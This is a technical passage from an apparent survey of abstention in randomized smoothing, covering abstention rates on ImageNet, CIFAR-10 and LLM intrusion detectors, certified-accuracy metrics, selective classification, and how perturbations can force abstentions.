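Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001 with three different numbers of votes. The table gives the share of images with each outcome.

| Votes | Correct, accurate | Correct, inaccurate | Incorrect, accurate | Incorrect, inaccurate | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 0% | 23% | 0% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 4% |
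| 10,000 | 69% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 1% |

(One sentence in their appendix puts the abstention rate for 10,000 votes at 4%. This is probably a slip, because 4% is the table's figure for 1,000 votes and the main text also gives 1% for 10,000.)

The decline is about what we would expect if nearly all these abstentions came from too few votes. PREDICT abstains mostly when the gap between the top two classes is below a threshold proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of votes. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, ten times as many votes should divide the abstention rate by √10, or about 3.2. Starting from 12%, this gives 3.8% and then 1.2%, which round to the observed 4% and 1%. By the same rule, the rate would be about 0.4% for 100,000 votes.

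Each tenfold increase also takes ten times as much computation. A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes and 15 seconds with 10,000.

The images on which PREDICT abstains are harder to classify than average. With 100 votes, 26% of its answers were incorrect, compared with about 64% of the additional answers it gave when the number of votes was raised to 10,000. Cohen and colleagues concluded that using only 100 votes lowers accuracy only slightly in practice.

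### Abstention by noise level

CERTIFY needs one class to have a majority, so it should abstain more often than PREDICT when the noise is heavy. On ImageNet, CERTIFY's share of correct answers falls as σ rises, but Cohen and colleagues' tables don't separate abstentions from wrong answers. Their released logs show which images it abstained on, so anyone could count them, but papers on smoothing rarely report abstention rates.

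Súkeník and colleagues are an exception. They evaluated Cohen and colleagues' certification method at four noise levels. They don't name the dataset beside these results, but it is almost certainly CIFAR-10, because the accuracies are within about two percentage points of Cohen and colleagues' figures for that dataset.

| σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
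| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% | 21.8% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% | 33.5% |

Each doubling of σ roughly doubles the abstention rate. Between the lowest and highest noise levels, the share of correct answers falls by 34 points, while abstentions rise by 25 points and wrong answers by 9. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that abstention may contribute more than misclassification to the fall in accuracy.

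The smoothed classifier would not necessarily have been right on those 25% of images. The last column shows that its answers also became less reliable, even though it abstained on more of the difficult images. At σ = 0.25, Däubener and colleagues' procedure abstained on roughly 3% of CIFAR-10 images even though the leader was correct, which is about a third of the 8.6% abstention rate in the table. This suggests that the leader is wrong in most abstentions, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used somewhat different procedures.

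Súkeník and colleagues suggest bounding the runner-up's probability directly or drawing more votes to choose the candidate, but they don't report how many abstentions each remedy would prevent. Bounding the runner-up directly would probably help more at σ = 1, since Voráček's direct bound clearly raised the average certified radius there.

### Language models with 200 votes

Each vote from a large language model takes a lot of computation, so certification has to use fewer of them. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, that classify network traffic as normal or as one of several types of attack. Li adds Gaussian noise to numerical features of a connection, such as packet counts and port numbers, and writes the result as text for the model to classify. CERTIFY uses 20 votes to choose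 a class and 200 to bound its probability.

An attacker can set some of the features directly, such as the sizes of the packets they send, but not others, such as the number of bytes the server sends back. Li first fine-tuned the models on clean examples and noisy copies of them, with noise on only the controllable features. Li then compared noise on only those features with noise on all features, at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The table gives the abstention rates for three datasets, each with 120 to 168 test connections. The last column is for models trained on four noisy copies of each example instead of two.

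| Dataset | Model | Noise on all features, two copies | Noise on controllable features, two copies | Noise on controllable features, four copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3 | 68% | 8% | 16% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3 | 44% | 14% | 6% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3 | 15% | 3% | 4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3 | 76% | 78% | 12% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3 | 27% | 60% | 3% |

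With 200 votes, the candidate needs at least 123, or 61.5%, so one might expect the small sample to cause many of the abstentions. Li tested this by raising the number of votes to 1,000, using the four-copy models for RT-IoT2022 and the two-copy models for the other datasets. If all the abstentions came from majorities that were too narrow to detect, five times as many votes should cut the rate by a factor of about 2.2. This happened only for LLaMA3 on HIKARI-2021, where the rate fell from 9.2% to 4.2%. For LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018 it fell only from 9.4% to 8.8%, and for Qwen3 on the same data from 23.1% to 17.5%. (The 200-vote rates in this test differ from those in the table by up to 9 points, so small differences between Li's rates mean little.)

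Adding votes helps so little because the tally is rarely close. For LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018, the median certified radius was 0.456, which is the radius that 200 unanimous votes give at this σ. So at least half of the certified connections had unanimous votes.

A low abstention rate doesn't by itself mean that a model is robust to noise, because noise can make the votes agree on a wrong class as well as scatter them. On HIKARI-2021 with noise on all features, LLaMA3 abstained on only 15% of connections, but 33% were correct with a certified radius of at least 0.05. A model that always gave the same answer would do equally well on this test set, which has three classes of equal size.

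### Training on the same noise

Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images because, in high dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always changes an image substantially. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at σ = 0.25 the noise has a length of about 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 14, many times the certified radius. The noisy images therefore hardly overlap with the clean ones, so training only on clean images leaves out the kind of images that f must classify for the vote.

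Training with noise at the same σ directly targets the probability of a vote for the true label. If we replace each vote with the score between 0 and 1 that the network gives the true label, this probability becomes the average score over the noise. The usual training loss on noisy images is minus the average of the logarithm of the score. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, reducing this loss raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the average score.

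*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* finds that certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet falls sharply when networks are not trained on noisy copies of the data. In Li's experiments on CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021, this training raised certified accuracy at radius 0.05 from between 14% and 57% to between 68% and 100%. These figures combine the effect on abstentions with the effect on wrong answers.

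On RT-IoT2022, doubling the number of noisy copies from two to four lowered the abstention rate from 78% to 12% for LLaMA3 and from 60% to 3% for Qwen3. With two copies, LLaMA3's top class had a mean vote probability of only 0.40, and 78% of the connections had no majority class. With four copies, the top class's probability was above 0.8 on 76% of the connections. The share of connections on which the top class was correct also rose, from 36% to 83%, so the model had not simply learned to repeat the same wrong answer.

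More noisy copies don't always help. For LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018, they raised the abstention rate from 8% to 16%, and the share of connections where the leading class was correct fell from 82% to 74%. Li interprets this as too much regularisation, meaning the extra noise kept the model from learning useful distinctions.

### Noise on fewer features

Li attributes most of the fall from 68% to 8% in the first comparison to a mismatch between training and test noise, so it is weaker evidence than it looks for adding noise only to the features an attacker controls. An attacker controls 14 of the 25 features in CIC-IDS-2018. The models were trained with noise on only those 14, so adding noise to all 25 during testing also altered 11 features that had no noise during training.

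To make a fairer comparison, Li trained separate models with noise on all features. For LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was 57% for the new model, 4% for the mismatched model, and 76% for the model trained and tested with noise only on controllable features. Matching the noise therefore closed 53 of the 72 points between the latter two models. The reason for the remaining 19-point gap is unclear, because Li says in one place that the test noise for the new models covered all features and in another that it covered only the controllable ones.

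On the other two datasets, the new LLaMA3 models had higher certified accuracy than the ones trained with noise on controllable features, with 99% against 82% on HIKARI-2021 and 67% against 4% on RT-IoT2022. Li also tested the new models with noise on random sets of features, each as large as the controllable set. Average certified accuracy over all models and datasets was 72% with the random sets and 70% with the controllable features. For models trained with noise in every feature, the choice of which features received noise at test time made little difference on average.

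The better argument for adding noise to only some features is that a certificate needs to cover only the changes an attacker can make. If the attacker can't alter the number of bytes a server sends back, adding noise to that number may cause abstentions without protecting against anything. But the certificate no longer holds if someone finds a way to alter a feature that was left without noise.

### Denoising and lowering σ

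Another approach is to put a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem allows any base classifier, so the two networks together can serve as f with the same guarantee. The classifier then receives images more like the clean ones it trained on, which should raise p_A. But a denoiser can't recover details that the noise has destroyed, and if it fills them in differently on each noisy copy, the votes will still be split. Work on denoising usually reports certified accuracy, which doesn't show how much of any gain comes from fewer abstentions.

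Lowering σ for every input reduces abstention, but it also reduces the largest radius that CERTIFY can return. If σ were lowered only for the inputs on which CERTIFY abstains, the usual certificate wouldn't be valid, because the theorem assumes that g uses the same σ at x and at every perturbed version of x. When σ depends on the input, a perturbation could change the noise level as well as the image.

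Súkeník and colleagues calculated that if p_A = 0.999 at a CIFAR-10 image, a certificate for that image can't cover any point where σ is more than 4.7% lower. For ImageNet the limit is 0.6%. The limits are tight because the length of the noise hardly varies in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the length is about 1.3% of its average, so even a 5% change in σ produces noisy images that barely overlap with the original ones, and f may classify them quite differently. Súkeník and colleagues designed a noise level that varies slowly enough to give valid certificates, but it didn't significantly change accuracy on CIFAR-10.

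### Experiments that always return an answer

Some smoothed classifiers never abstain. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) classify Windows programs as malicious or benign by a majority of 50 votes. They add noise to some features of the program and delete others. Their detector always returns the class with more votes, but it certifies that answer only if a lower bound on the class's probability is above 1/2. It classified 99.81% of unmodified programs correctly.

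At α = 0.001, both PREDICT and CERTIFY would abstain unless one class received at least 37 of the 50 votes. Giri and colleagues count a 30-to-20 vote as an ordinary answer, so their accuracy figures don't show how often a procedure with an error guarantee would have abstained.

Researchers sometimes have good reason to make a classifier answer every query. *Robust Privacy* reports abstentions when it measures the certified radius, because an input that fails certification has no radius to report. But it does not let the classifier abstain when it tests attacks that try to reconstruct private data or copy the model. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the classifier often abstained, and smoothing would appear to protect privacy better than it does.

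## How abstentions are scored, and the comparison with selective classification

Papers on randomized smoothing usually summarise a test run by its certified accuracy at several radii. An image counts toward certified accuracy at radius r only if CERTIFY returns its true label with a certified radius of at least r. An abstention therefore scores the same as a wrong answer, as does a correct answer with too small a radius. At r = 0, certified accuracy is the share of all images that CERTIFY answers correctly, which Cohen and colleagues call the standard accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

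This convention stops a system from raising its score by declining hard images, but it also makes very different systems look alike. Suppose two systems each process 1,000 images, with these results.

| Outcome | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, radius at least 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Correct, smaller radius | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | 380 | 50 |
| Abstained | 20 | 350 |

Both systems have a certified accuracy of 50% at radius 0.5 and 60% at radius 0, but 39% of System 1's answers are wrong, compared with 8% of System 2's. A hospital that can pass unanswered images to a radiologist would much prefer System 2.

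How much better System 2 is depends on the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for an abstention, the average penalty per image is 0.38 + 0.02c for System 1 and 0.05 + 0.35c for System 2. At c = 0.2, that is 0.384 against 0.12. The two are equal only at c = 1, the value that certified accuracy at radius 0 assumes. At c = 1, abstaining is never better than guessing, because a wrong guess has the same penalty as an abstention. Replacing every abstention with the leading class could therefore raise certified accuracy at radius 0 but not lower it, although the procedure would lose its error guarantee.

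One remedy is to give abstentions their own loss. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) does this for classifiers under attack, though not for smoothing certificates, and looks for a classifier that does well even when the exact loss is unknown during training.

The score also doesn't show how many wrong answers carry a certificate. In an ImageNet experiment with σ = 0.5, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports that smoothing certified 70.06% of images at radius 0.14, but certified accuracy was 56.08%. The difference is 14% of all images, so about one certificate in five was for a wrong answer.

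### Approximate certified accuracy and its correction

Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracies. The exact figure would be the share of test images on which g is correct and gives the same answer everywhere within radius r. CERTIFY can miss some of these images, because g is often robust beyond the radius that CERTIFY can prove. It can also count an image that doesn't qualify, since each certificate may be false with probability up to α.

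Misses only make the published figure too low. Theorem 6 of Cohen and colleagues corrects for false certificates, which could make it too high. If CERTIFY counts Y of m test images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ

exact certified accuracy ≥ [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

Here ρ is the allowed probability that this bound fails, which the user chooses separately from α.

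In the proof, an image is bad if g is wrong on it or changes its answer within radius r. CERTIFY counts a bad image with probability at most α, so the expected number of bad images among the Y is at most α times the number of bad images. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent variables is likely to exceed its expected value, given the variance of each, and it supplies the two terms with ln(1/ρ). Any counted images beyond the resulting limit must be good. The number of bad images is unknown, so the last step replaces it under the square root with m, its largest possible value.

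For 500 images, 49% of them certified, and α = ρ = 0.001, the three deductions are 0.10, 0.53 and 0.46 percentage points. That leaves 47.91%, and dividing by 0.999 gives 47.96%. The exact binomial distribution gives a slightly higher bound than Bernstein's inequality. Even if all 500 images were bad, CERTIFY would count more than four of them as certified with probability 0.0002. So at least 241 of the 245 certified images are good, which is 48.2% of the 500.

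The correction shrinks as the test set grows. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it lowers a certified accuracy of 42% to 41.8%. Cohen and colleagues omit it from their results because it is negligible when α is small.

The theorem assumes that the noise for different images is independent. If every image used the same noise vectors, the expected number of false certificates among 500 images would still be at most 0.5, but the false certificates could all occur together. Markov's inequality, which doesn't need independence, then gives an upper bound of 0.5/0.001 = 500 false certificates at ρ = 0.001, which is no restriction on 500 images.

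Theorem 6 also applies only to the images in the test set. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, and a share of 49% in a random sample of that size has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The uncertainty about other images is therefore larger than the whole correction for false certificates.

### Average certified radius

Certified accuracy is a different number at each radius, so one method can score higher than another at some radii and lower at others. Many papers therefore compare methods by their average certified radius. Each correctly classified image contributes its certified radius to this average, while abstentions and wrong answers contribute zero.

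Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using this metric. They surveyed papers at major conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that customised the model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of the ten reported the average certified radius, and seven based their claim on it alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

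Their main objection is that a useless classifier can score arbitrarily high. A classifier that always returns the same class gets unanimous votes on every image. With n unanimous votes, CERTIFY's radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), which grows without limit as n increases. Wrong answers count as zero, but images that belong to the chosen class raise the average.

Sun and colleagues compare this constant classifier with one that gives the true label 90% of the votes on every image. They use two equally common classes and set σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

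| Votes | Constant classifier, right on half the images | 90% of votes for the true label on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of votes grows. Beyond 200 votes, the constant classifier always scores higher, even though it is wrong on half the images and the other classifier is right on all of them. At the usual 100,000 votes, the constant classifier scores about 1.9, while the other cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

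This happens because the radius rises steeply when the votes are nearly unanimous. Raising a vote probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as an image gains when its true label's share of the votes rises from zero to 76%. An image that moves from an abstention to a correct answer with a bare majority adds almost nothing. Training for a high average radius therefore provides little incentive to reduce abstentions.

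Sun and colleagues found that, compared with plain training on noisy images, newer published methods produced more CIFAR-10 images on which the true label got nearly all the votes, but also more on which it got nearly none. To test whether neglecting hard images was enough to raise the average certified radius, they trained a network that discarded images with few correct votes, sampled the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that still fooled the network on them. At σ = 1, the average radius rose from 0.534 with plain training to 0.844, higher than any earlier method in their comparison, while the share of images answered correctly fell from 51.5% to 42.0%. They don't say how many of the lost correct answers became abstentions and how many became errors.

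The newer methods raise certified accuracy at large radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but they lose accuracy at small radii, and a single average hides that loss. Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. If the number of votes differs between experiments, they suggest reporting the distribution of the true label's vote probability over the test images, estimated from about 100,000 votes per image. If one model has a larger share of images above each probability threshold from one half upward, it is better for any number of votes.

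However, neither replacement separates abstentions from errors. When the true label gets 30% of the votes, CERTIFY returns a wrong answer if the other 70% go to one wrong class, but abstains if they are scattered over many classes. To distinguish the two, a paper would also have to report the vote share of the strongest wrong class, or simply the abstention rate.

### Reporting abstentions or forcing an answer

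*Robust Privacy* (2026) uses the certified radius as a measure of privacy, because an observer who sees only g's answer cannot tell the input apart from others within that radius. The paper reports abstentions when it measures certificates but forces an answer when it tests attacks.

In an experiment on classifying medical records as high-risk or not, the abstention rate rose from 0.09% at σ = 0.1 to 8.12% at σ = 1 with 1,000 votes per record. With 5,000 votes, it rose from 0.03% to 3.63%. Leaving out the uncertified records would overstate the protection.

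The paper also tests an attack that reconstructs a typical face for one person in a face-recognition system. The attacker makes small changes to a synthetic image and watches when the returned name changes. The attack succeeded 73% of the time on the unprotected model and 4% on a smoothed one with σ = 0.1 and 100 votes. In this test the smoothed model always returned the name with the most votes, so abstentions can't explain the drop.

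Both choices are reasonable for what they measure, but they describe different systems. Nothing bounds the probability that a forced answer differs from g(x). Some of the attack experiments used only ten votes per query. With ten votes in the estimation sample and the paper's α of 0.01, CERTIFY would answer only if all ten agreed. A service that abstained would also reveal to an attacker that the vote was close.

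### Selective classification

Research on classifiers that may decline to answer is much older than randomized smoothing. Chow published an optimal rule for when to decline in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose again that the penalty is 1 for an error and c for an abstention. If the most likely label for an input has probability q, answering with that label has an average penalty of 1 − q. The classifier should therefore answer when 1 − q is at most c and abstain otherwise. At c = 0.2, it answers only if some label has a probability of at least 80%.

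Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates. If lowering c slightly makes the classifier decline another 1% of inputs, those inputs all had an error probability close to c, so the share of all inputs answered wrongly falls by about c × 1%. Adding up these small steps gives the error rate at any threshold without checking any labels. The calculation requires the true label probabilities, which are rarely available for photographs.

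El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the subject its present name. In their framework, a selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier h and a rule s, where s(x) is 1 if the system answers on x and 0 if it declines. (They also allow values in between, for rules that decide at random.) Two numbers describe how well it works:

- coverage = E[s(x)], the share of inputs it answers;
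- selective risk = E[loss × s(x)] / coverage, which is the error rate among answered inputs if each error counts as 1.

If a classifier abstains whenever its confidence score falls below a threshold, raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers the selective risk. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on this curve. One is to assign a loss to each abstention, as Chow did, and the other is to cap the selective risk and maximise coverage.

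El-Yaniv and Wiener study selective classifiers that never err. They assume that one classifier in a known family labels every input correctly. The system keeps every classifier in the family that fits the training data and answers only when they all agree. The perfect classifier is always among them, so a unanimous answer must be right. For a finite family, the share of declined inputs falls in proportion to 1/m for m training examples. For some infinite families, including linear classifiers, some input distributions force any system with zero risk to decline every input.

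This system also abstains when votes disagree, but its votes come from different classifiers applied to the same unaltered input, and one of those classifiers is known to be right. In randomized smoothing, the votes come from one network applied to noisy copies of the input, and they can all agree on the wrong class.

### Guaranteeing the error rate of a neural network's answers

Deep networks have no such family of candidates, so Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use labelled examples to choose a threshold. Their method needs a trained network, a target error rate, a failure rate δ and a confidence score, such as the network's largest output after the outputs are scaled to add up to 1.

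1. Rank a fresh set of labelled examples by confidence.
2. Pick a threshold, count the errors among the examples above it, and compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. Repeat by binary search, using an equal share of δ at each step.

The upper bound is again the Clopper–Pearson bound. CERTIFY applies it to votes on one image to learn about g, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv apply it to labelled images to learn about errors.

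The CIFAR-10 experiment used a network that classified 93.5% of all images correctly, and set the threshold using about 5,000 labelled images. With a target error rate of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the remaining test images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those answers wrong.

The published guarantees look too strong, though. At the 1% target, about 31 of the 3,911 answered images in the labelled set were wrong. With δ = 0.001 divided over 13 search steps, the upper bound should be about 1.5%, but their table gives 0.99%. That figure corresponds to a confidence of roughly 88% instead of 99.9%. The error rates measured on the remaining images don't depend on this calculation. (The proof also overlooks that the labels steer the search, so the thresholds are not fixed in advance. Dividing δ by the number of possible thresholds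 instead of the number of steps would avoid this problem at a moderate cost in coverage.)

### Doubt about the label and doubt about g(x)

A selective classifier abstains when its answer may not be the true label, whereas PREDICT abstains when the class predicted most often in its noisy samples may not be g(x). The table compares the two guarantees.

| | PREDICT | Geifman and El-Yaniv's method |
|---|---|---|
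| Limits | the probability of returning a class other than g(x) | the share of answers that differ from the true label |
| Applies to | any one input | inputs from the same source as the labelled set, on average |
| Source of randomness | the noise | the choice of labelled examples |
| Needs labels | no | yes |
| Effect of a larger sample | fewer abstentions | a tighter bound, so more coverage for the same target |

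If most of f's votes on an image go to a wrong label, PREDICT returns that label given enough votes, whereas a good selective classifier should abstain.

As the number of votes grows, PREDICT moves toward full coverage on the risk–coverage curve, apart from exact ties, and the error rate among its answers approaches that of g. CERTIFY may still abstain on images without a majority class, but its answers can also be wrong because g can be wrong.

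### Few votes as an accidental filter

With few votes, PREDICT behaves somewhat like a selective classifier. Cohen and colleagues' published ImageNet results at σ = 0.25 let us calculate its accuracy on the inputs it answers.

| Votes | Coverage | Correct, as a share of all images | Correct, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 65% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 68% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 69% | 70% |

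The published percentages are whole numbers, so the last column could be off by up to about a percentage point. Even so, using fewer votes clearly lowers the share of all images answered correctly and raises the share of answers that are correct.

Using 100 votes instead of 10,000 removed nearly a quarter of the errors (7 of 30 percentage points) and about 6% of the right answers (4 of 69 points).

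An ideal filter would decline only wrong answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses this ideal, called perfect ordering, as the upper limit on accuracy at each level of coverage. At 88% coverage, perfect ordering would raise g's accuracy on answered images to about 79%, while declining images at random would leave it at 70%. PREDICT was not designed to filter out wrong answers, but its 74% is a little under halfway between the two.

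The filter works because the vote gap acts as a confidence score. Images on which noise easily changes f's output tend to be hard for f to classify, so a small gap often goes with a wrong label. When n is small, PREDICT requires the lead to be a larger share of the votes, so choosing n also sets a confidence threshold.

The medical records in *Robust Privacy* show much the same effect. At σ = 1, raising the number of votes from 1,000 to 5,000 cut abstentions by 4.5 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.3 points. If the accuracy figures count abstentions as errors, about half of the extra answers were right, which is no better than guessing at random between the two classes. Of the answers given with 1,000 votes, 89% were right.

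PREDICT's guarantee does not imply this pattern, because it does not involve the true labels. Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier gives 99% of its votes to the wrong label on half of all inputs and 55% to the true label on the other half. With 100 votes, PREDICT answers almost every input in the first half but only 1% of those in the second, where its answers would be right, so about 99% of the answers it gives are wrong. With 10,000 votes, it answers every input, and half of its answers are wrong.

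Even where the filter helps, the user can't set it to a chosen error rate. Taking more votes also weakens the filter, though it improves the procedure in every other respect.

### Setting a vote threshold on purpose

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) uses votes to decide which images to accept. It adds noise to the output of the network's encoder instead of to the image, and takes 100 votes. On CIFAR-10, it accepts an image only if one class gets at least 33 votes. This threshold is set so that at most 10% of images are both correctly classified and rejected.

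This rule limits how many correct answers the filter rejects, but not how many wrong ones it accepts. It uses no confidence bound and doesn't test which class is ahead. A vote of 33 to 20 with the rest scattered would pass, although PREDICT would abstain on it at α = 0.001. The paper reports higher accuracy under attack on accepted images than a rival training method achieved with the same share of correct answers rejected, but this measured result is not a guarantee.

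A guarantee for PREDICT's answers is easy to get with labelled images. Suppose someone fixes the number of votes at 100, runs PREDICT on 5,000 fresh labelled images and sees the same rates as in the ImageNet experiment. PREDICT would answer 4,400 images and get about 1,150 of them wrong, which is 26%. The 99.9% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate among its answers for new images from the same source would be about 28%. The bound holds even though the votes are random, as long as each image gets fresh noise, because the measured error rate then includes the effect of that randomness.

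One could also choose the threshold with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, using the vote gap or CERTIFY's lower bound as the confidence score. But the method's guarantee would cover only unperturbed images. An attacker could perturb an image on which the system normally abstains so that the vote clearly favors a wrong class, which would raise the error rate among answered inputs.

### Related guarantees for smoothed classifiers

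*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* comes close to a risk–coverage guarantee that accounts for attacks. It replaces CERTIFY's thousands of votes with a test that approves or rejects a prediction after one run of the network, and it uses a set of unlabelled images to choose how strict the test must be. It guarantees that, over future inputs, the probability that an attack changes the prediction and the test still approves it is at most a chosen level, such as 5%.

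The method calibrates on noisy copies of clean images, so it needs a margin to cover attacked ones. The theorem that limits how much a perturbation can change vote probabilities also limits how much it can change the probability of a false approval. For a target of 5% with r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the single-run version therefore uses a false-approval rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%, when calibrating on the clean images.

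This differs from selective risk in two respects. A false approval means that the prediction changed, so a prediction that was wrong before the attack and stayed the same does not count. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. The single-run test approved 56% of the ImageNet images, and at that coverage, a 5% joint rate would allow up to about 9% of approved predictions to have changed. The limit holds only on average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate.

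*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote probabilities and uses held-out data to turn the predictions into radii. Its coverage guarantee means that a predicted radius is valid with high probability, whereas coverage in selective classification is the share of inputs the system answers.

Neither method bounds the fraction of a smoothed classifier's answers that are wrong, and there seems to be no published guarantee that does so under attack. Such a guarantee would have to control both the labels and which inputs get an answer, and a perturbation can change whether an input gets an answer even when g(x) stays the same.

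## Perturbed inputs that make the predictor abstain

A certified radius R applies to g, but users see the output of PREDICT. A perturbation shorter than R can't change g's class, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it can make PREDICT abstain at a high rate by leaving the top class with just over half of the votes and the runner-up with just under half. They suggest proving a variant of their theorem with a smaller radius, within which the top class keeps a chosen margin over every other class, but they don't derive it.

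### A radius within which PREDICT still answers

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the main step. They wanted to guarantee that a classifier's confidence stays above a threshold under attack, so they bounded how far a perturbation can lower the average score of a class. If f gives a score of 1 to the class it votes for and 0 to the others, the average score is the vote probability. At distance d from x, the top class then has a vote probability of at least

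Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses the same bound. The probability falls exactly as fast as the bound allows if there are two classes and f is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the perturbation. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, it then falls to 0.68 at distance 0.4, 0.53 at 0.6 and 0.50 at R = 0.64.

Now let q be the vote probability at which PREDICT returns the top class 99% of the time, for a given n and α. The top class keeps at least this probability for every perturbation of length up to

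σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

We can call this the answering radius. It is valid for any number of classes. With 100 votes and α = 0.001, a class with 67 votes passes the test however the other 33 are distributed, because spreading them over several classes leaves the runner-up with fewer votes.

No published work seems to apply the bound to PREDICT, so the figures below are a new calculation from the binomial distribution. At α = 0.001, q is 0.767 for 100 votes, 0.589 for 1,000 and 0.528 for 10,000. The table gives the radii at σ = 0.5.

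| p_A | Radius for g | Answering radius, 10,000 votes | Answering radius, 1,000 votes | Answering radius, 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 | none |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

The two radii differ by σΦ⁻¹(q), or about 7σ/√n, regardless of p_A, so inputs with a small certified radius lose the largest share of it. The chance of an answer can fall quickly past the answering radius. With p_A = 0.9 and 100 votes, it may be as low as 98% at distance 0.3, 67% at 0.4, 13% at 0.5 and 0.4% at 0.6.

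Subtracting σΦ⁻¹(q) from the radius that CERTIFY returns gives a radius within which PREDICT should still return a class. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct class out to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of ImageNet images. On those images, PREDICT should return a class out to at least 0.32 with 100 votes, or 0.48 with 10,000.

If no class has a majority, the calculation also requires an upper bound on the runner-up's probability at distance d, which is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). With p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, g returns the same class up to a distance of 0.14, and PREDICT with 10,000 votes returns a class instead of abstaining up to roughly 0.11.

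### The error guarantee under attack

PREDICT's error guarantee holds for any fixed input, including a perturbed one. If the perturbation δ is within the radius R, g(x + δ) equals g(x), so PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α, however the attacker chose δ. The attacker can still often make PREDICT abstain with such a perturbation. If R comes from CERTIFY, it may itself be too large with probability up to α, so the total probability of returning a different class is at most 2α.

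This requires the system to draw fresh noise after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. If the system reused noise vectors that the attacker knew, the attacker could compute the votes in advance and search for a perturbation that makes those votes misleading.

The limit applies to each query separately, as it does with reruns after an abstention. With two classes and 100 votes, an attacker who submits an image from just inside R 1,000 times has up to about a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Taking more votes per query doesn't lower this figure at a near-tie, though the attacker must then place the image closer to the boundary. A spammer or malware author may need only one success, so a service should restrict repeated submissions.

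### Attacks on classifiers with few votes

*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) objects more generally that the certificate covers g, not the classifier people run. Near g's boundary, that classifier's answer varies from one call to the next. The paper studies a version that returns the majority class and never abstains.

Because the same perturbed image may succeed on one call and fail on the next, they define an adversarial example by its success rate. To succeed more than half of the time, an attacker must perturb the image by more than R. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, an 80% success rate against a majority vote of 100 samples requires a distance of at least about 0.70. Against PREDICT it requires about 0.91, because the wrong class needs 67 votes instead of 51. But PREDICT may fail to answer reliably at any distance between 0.28 and 0.91.

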